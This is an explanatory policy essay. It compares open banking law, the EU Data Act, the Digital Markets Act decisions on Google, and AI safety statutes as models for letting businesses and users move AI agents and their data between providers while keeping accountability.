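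The CFPB reportedly plans a compromise in which banks would answer a set number of requests for free and could charge for any beyond that. It sent a revised proposal to the White House for review in August 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reports that experts expected either the banks or the technology companies to sue, depending on the details of the fees.

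Private contracts settle much of what PSD2 settles by law, including who pays for a loss, who must carry insurance and who may audit whom. Large companies can negotiate these terms, but a six-person shop has to accept them. The federal rules do not cover business accounts. A bill in New York would cover small businesses, ban fees and allow penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but it was still in committee in June.

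AI agents have made it more urgent to settle who may ask for the data. Dodd-Frank counts an "agent, trustee, or representative" of a person as a consumer, though Congress was presumably not thinking of software when it passed the law in 2010. The CFPB is reconsidering which companies qualify. Major banks are already moving to keep AI agents out of customer accounts, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

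### Could the same law work for AI user data?

Moure and colleagues propose applying the PSD2 model to AI, which would require companies to share a user's "core context". The proposal depends on how a regulator defines "core user context", which is harder to define than a bank record because two assistants can produce different conclusions from the same conversation, whereas two banks will describe a £32 payment in much the same way.

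| Matter | With a bank account | What a regulator would have to decide for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Balances and payments | Whether to include stored inferences as well as transcripts and requested memories |
| Completeness | The customer can compare the copy with a statement | How anyone would notice a missing memory |
| Other people | Mostly names and payment references | What to do with an account of a sister's illness |
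| Frequency | Set limits on background requests | Whether the user gets one copy or continuous access |
| Recipients | Firms with a financial licence | Who issues licences, and whether they cover conduct as well as security |
| Price | Free in the EU, disputed in the US | Who pays to transfer years of conversations |
| Loss | The bank refunds the money | What a company owes for a leaked secret |

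Defining context seems manageable for a first version of the rule. A regulator could require services to export transcripts, memories the user asked the assistant to save, and any inferences the service has stored, each with its date and source. The rule could exclude conclusions that a model draws only while answering. To check compliance, an inspector could open a test account, tell the assistant twenty facts over a month, and see whether the export contained everything the assistant later used.

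This would also give companies a reason to store less. If the law covers only saved inferences, a company could have its model make them again each time, which would shrink the export without making the assistant less capable. The inspector's test would catch some of this, because it compares the export with the assistant's behaviour rather than its files.

Loss is a more serious difference, because a bank can refund €300 but nobody can make a competitor, an employer or a spouse forget what they have read. The rules for AI would therefore have to rely more on prevention. Moure and colleagues propose "data firewalls" to stop companies from using intimate conversations for targeted advertising, and a private mode by default for sensitive questions. They also point to FDX, the industry standard for sharing American bank data, which builds security requirements into the interface. MCP's scope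 does not currently include permissions for individual topics, which would let someone share their diet but withhold their diagnosis.

Even banks that dislike mandates accept part of this. JPMorganChase's *Open banking should be built on trust* argues that any company receiving financial data should meet strong standards for security, privacy and liability. Strict rules for its competitors benefit the bank, but they also benefit customers whose data has moved.

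Open banking also leaves the shop's money and records at its bank while another firm reads the records, so the shop does not lose its evidence. But a customer who changes AI hosts may lose all access to the old host, and a law on cloud computing is the closer precedent for that case.

### Leaving a host under the EU Data Act

The EU Data Act has applied since September 2025 and gives business customers a right to leave a cloud service. A contract cannot require more than two months' notice. The old host then normally has 30 days to help with the move, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. After that, the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve data.

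Until 12 January 2027, a host may charge for the switch, but no more than the switch costs the host. From that date, it cannot charge at all, even for transferring the data out. The ban does not cover penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, so a shop that signed up for two years could still find it expensive to leave before the two years are up.

The Act does not mention hosted AI models. Its definition of a cloud service is broad enough to include software that customers use over the Internet, so the shop's agent supplier would probably fall under it if the shop were in the EU. A company that rents out a model would probably fall under it too, though it could argue that a model is not the kind of adjustable computing resource the definition describes. Services built specially for one customer are exempt from some of the duties.

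The customer's right to take data covers what it puts in, the results it gets out, and the data its use generates, but not the host's trade secrets or intellectual property. The shop's chat history should qualify, but the model's weights do not. It is unclear whether learned memory qualifies. A note that "this customer buys for a school" comes from the shop's conversations, but the host might argue that exporting all such notes would reveal how its system works.

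The Data Act comes close to requiring functional portability only for hosts that rent out basic computing power. They must take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results from the new service. Hosts of finished software just have to provide open interfaces and export the data in a common, machine-readable format. If an agent handled 90 returns correctly at the old host and 60 at the new one, that drop would not breach the Act.

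Switching rights can also damage accountability. Contracts must guarantee that the old host erases the customer's exportable data once the switch is complete and the retrieval period has ended. Suppose the shop gives notice on 1 April and its host waives the notice period. With 30 days for the move and 30 for retrieval, the host could erase the data on 31 May. If a shopper then complains in June about a refund in March, the shop would have only the records it copied. Other laws may require the host to keep some records for longer, but a small business should not rely on that.

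Erasure protects privacy, so requiring hosts to keep everything would be a poor solution. A legislator could instead require the old host to hand over a signed copy of its action logs before deleting them. The shop could then prove what its agent had done without leaving its customers' conversations on the old host's servers.

### What the Digital Markets Act requires of Google

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on a few very large platforms, called gatekeepers. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission issued two binding decisions specifying how Google must meet its duties towards competing AI services.

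The first concerns Android phones, which about 60% of mobile users in Europe have. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* says that key features, such as starting an assistant by voice or letting it act in other apps, were "almost exclusively available to Gemini". Google must open 11 such features to competing assistants, free of charge and as effectively as it does for its own. A user could ask Claude or ChatGPT to order the items on a shopping list, and the assistant would place the order through the supermarket's app in the background. Google has until 1 August 2027 to make most of these changes and another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

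The second decision requires Google to share anonymised search data with competing search engines from January 2027, at a price set by a formula (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). AI chatbots that offer search are also eligible to receive the data. Google may first assess whether a recipient poses a serious risk to security or data protection.

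For five of the Android features, including the one that operates other apps, Google may admit only assistants that meet standards for privacy, security and integrity. Google and independent third parties will certify them, and each assessment may take no more than four weeks. The aim is sensible, since an assistant that can read a screen and press buttons could empty a bank account. But Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises the Commission for giving Google back discretion that the Commission's April draft had removed.

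PSD2 avoids this conflict of interest because a public regulator, not a bank, decides which firms get a licence. Google has less discretion than it had under Android's old contracts, because it cannot add commercial conditions and has to consult others on the terms. Whether these limits are enough will depend on which applicants it rejects after applications open in May 2027.

Both decisions help competitors reach users, but neither lets users take what an assistant has learned about them to another service. The DMA does require gatekeepers to offer continuous, real-time data portability on the services the Commission has designated. For Google, these include Search, Android and YouTube, but not Gemini. The DMA already covers "virtual assistants" as a category, so the Commission could designate one without new legislation.

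### Who has to answer under the AI laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act place duties on companies and other users of AI, not on protocols. This is sensible because a protocol cannot pay a fine or switch anything off.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both are aimed at companies that develop the most powerful models, and their main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Both laws require published safety frameworks and reports of critical safety incidents. These incidents involve dangers on the scale of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, so an unapproved £80 refund falls far below the threshold.

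The EU AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or model and put it on the market, from deployers, who use a system in their work. If the shop were in the EU, it would be a deployer and its supplier probably a provider. Most of the strict duties apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring or credit scoring. For these uses, both parties must keep the logs they control for at least six months. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. A refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, but its provider must still make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI.

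Under the Act, a company that supplies parts for a high-risk system normally has to agree in writing to give the provider information and technical help. The Act exempts those who publish tools under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The exemption covers some of the people who maintain open protocols.

| Law | Who has the duty | Main duties | What happens when the shop changes host |
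|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Nothing changes if the new host rents the same model; otherwise it depends on the new model's developer |
| RAISE Act | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | The same |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers | Depend on the model and the use | The shop remains a deployer; the new provider has its own duties |
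| EU Data Act | Cloud hosts | Help with leaving, export, then erasure | The old host's duties to help end when the switch is complete |

When the shop moves its files to a new host, the old host remains responsible for what it did, the new host becomes responsible for what it does, and the shop keeps its own obligations. If the shop switches to a supplier that rents the same Claude model from Amazon, Anthropic's duties as a developer do not change. If it switches to a small company's model, duties that depend on revenue may no longer apply. If it downloads a model, the developer may still have to publish a safety framework but will not see the incidents it is supposed to report.

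None of these laws requires the £50 approval step that the shop avoided by leaving its strict host. They set minimum requirements for catastrophic risks and for sensitive decisions such as hiring, but leave most of agents' ordinary work to contracts and general consumer law. For that work, easier switching weakens control somewhat. A rule like PSD2's two proofs of identity would fill the gap, for example by requiring a person's approval before any agent pays out more than a set amount. The rule would have to bind every host that serves the market, and someone would have to choose the amount.

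### Should governments mandate or monitor?

Chan expects private companies to build most of the infrastructure that agents need. People are more likely to buy an agent they can control, so its maker has a reason to offer spending limits, previews and ways to undo mistakes. Websites have a reason to help useful agents and block harmful ones. Chan thinks only one job clearly requires a government: letting agents' credentials be checked against official identity records. Otherwise, he thinks governments should monitor whether private systems are secure, fair to all agents and compatible with one another, but he doesn't think significant intervention is warranted yet.

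Under Chan's approach to monitoring, consumer protection agencies would test new agents, and cybersecurity agencies would help organisations find weaknesses. If the tests went badly, governments could bring companies together to agree on standards, regulate them, or set up trusted institutions to provide what was missing. Chan warns that governments may lack the technical skill to build such systems, that lobbying could spoil the result, and that people may avoid government systems for fear of surveillance.

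The history of open banking supports his caution about speed. The Commission proposed PSD2 in 2013, and the technical rules for access took effect in September 2019. American regulators began work on their version in 2016 and were still rewriting it ten years later. Most prominent agents supported MCP about a year after its first release, without any law requiring it.

But Chan's argument is weaker for portability than for control, because a spending limit helps sell an agent, whereas a good export tool helps customers leave. He accepts that companies may have incentives to lock users in, but wrote that there was no evidence yet of agent infrastructure that failed to work together. There is now some evidence, since OpenAI kept ChatGPT's memories from outside developers even when users consented, and the Commission found that Google had reserved important Android features for Gemini. Google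 and Anthropic did build tools for importing a competitor's chats without being told to. But companies have an obvious reason to make it easy to join, so a regulator should pay more attention to how easy they make it to leave.

Chaffer adds that an agent with perfect credentials and its user's permission is still useless if services refuse it access. He calls the result "agentic inequality", meaning that some people's agents can do less because the agents' makers have worse access. Monitoring would reveal this inequality but would not fix it.

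Mandates can also be faster than PSD2. The Commission opened its Android proceedings on 27 January 2026 and decided them less than six months later, because the DMA already contained a general duty and only the details were missing. A law that required "effective export" of AI user data, and left a regulator to specify the format, could be updated as assistants changed. But companies can fight over every detail, and a regulator that understands the technology poorly could lock in the wrong format.

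Chan's view would gain support if, over the next year or two, assistant providers voluntarily let users export complete, labelled memories, and hosts won customers because they had better records and approval steps. The case for mandates would be stronger if exports stayed partial while imports improved, if prices for access rose well above the cost of providing it, or if customers who left strict hosts tended to choose lax ones. In that last case, the right response would be a minimum standard for all hosts, not a limit on leaving.

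From January 2027, the Data Act will stop hosts from charging EU customers for switching, but the same hosts can go on charging customers elsewhere. If European businesses then change AI suppliers noticeably more often than similar businesses in Britain or the United States, the charges were a real barrier. If they do not, the barrier was probably something the Act barely touches, such as an agent's learned memory or the quality of its work after the move. A regulator that also recorded disputed payments and missing logs after each switch could find out whether the extra freedom had made anyone harder to hold to account.
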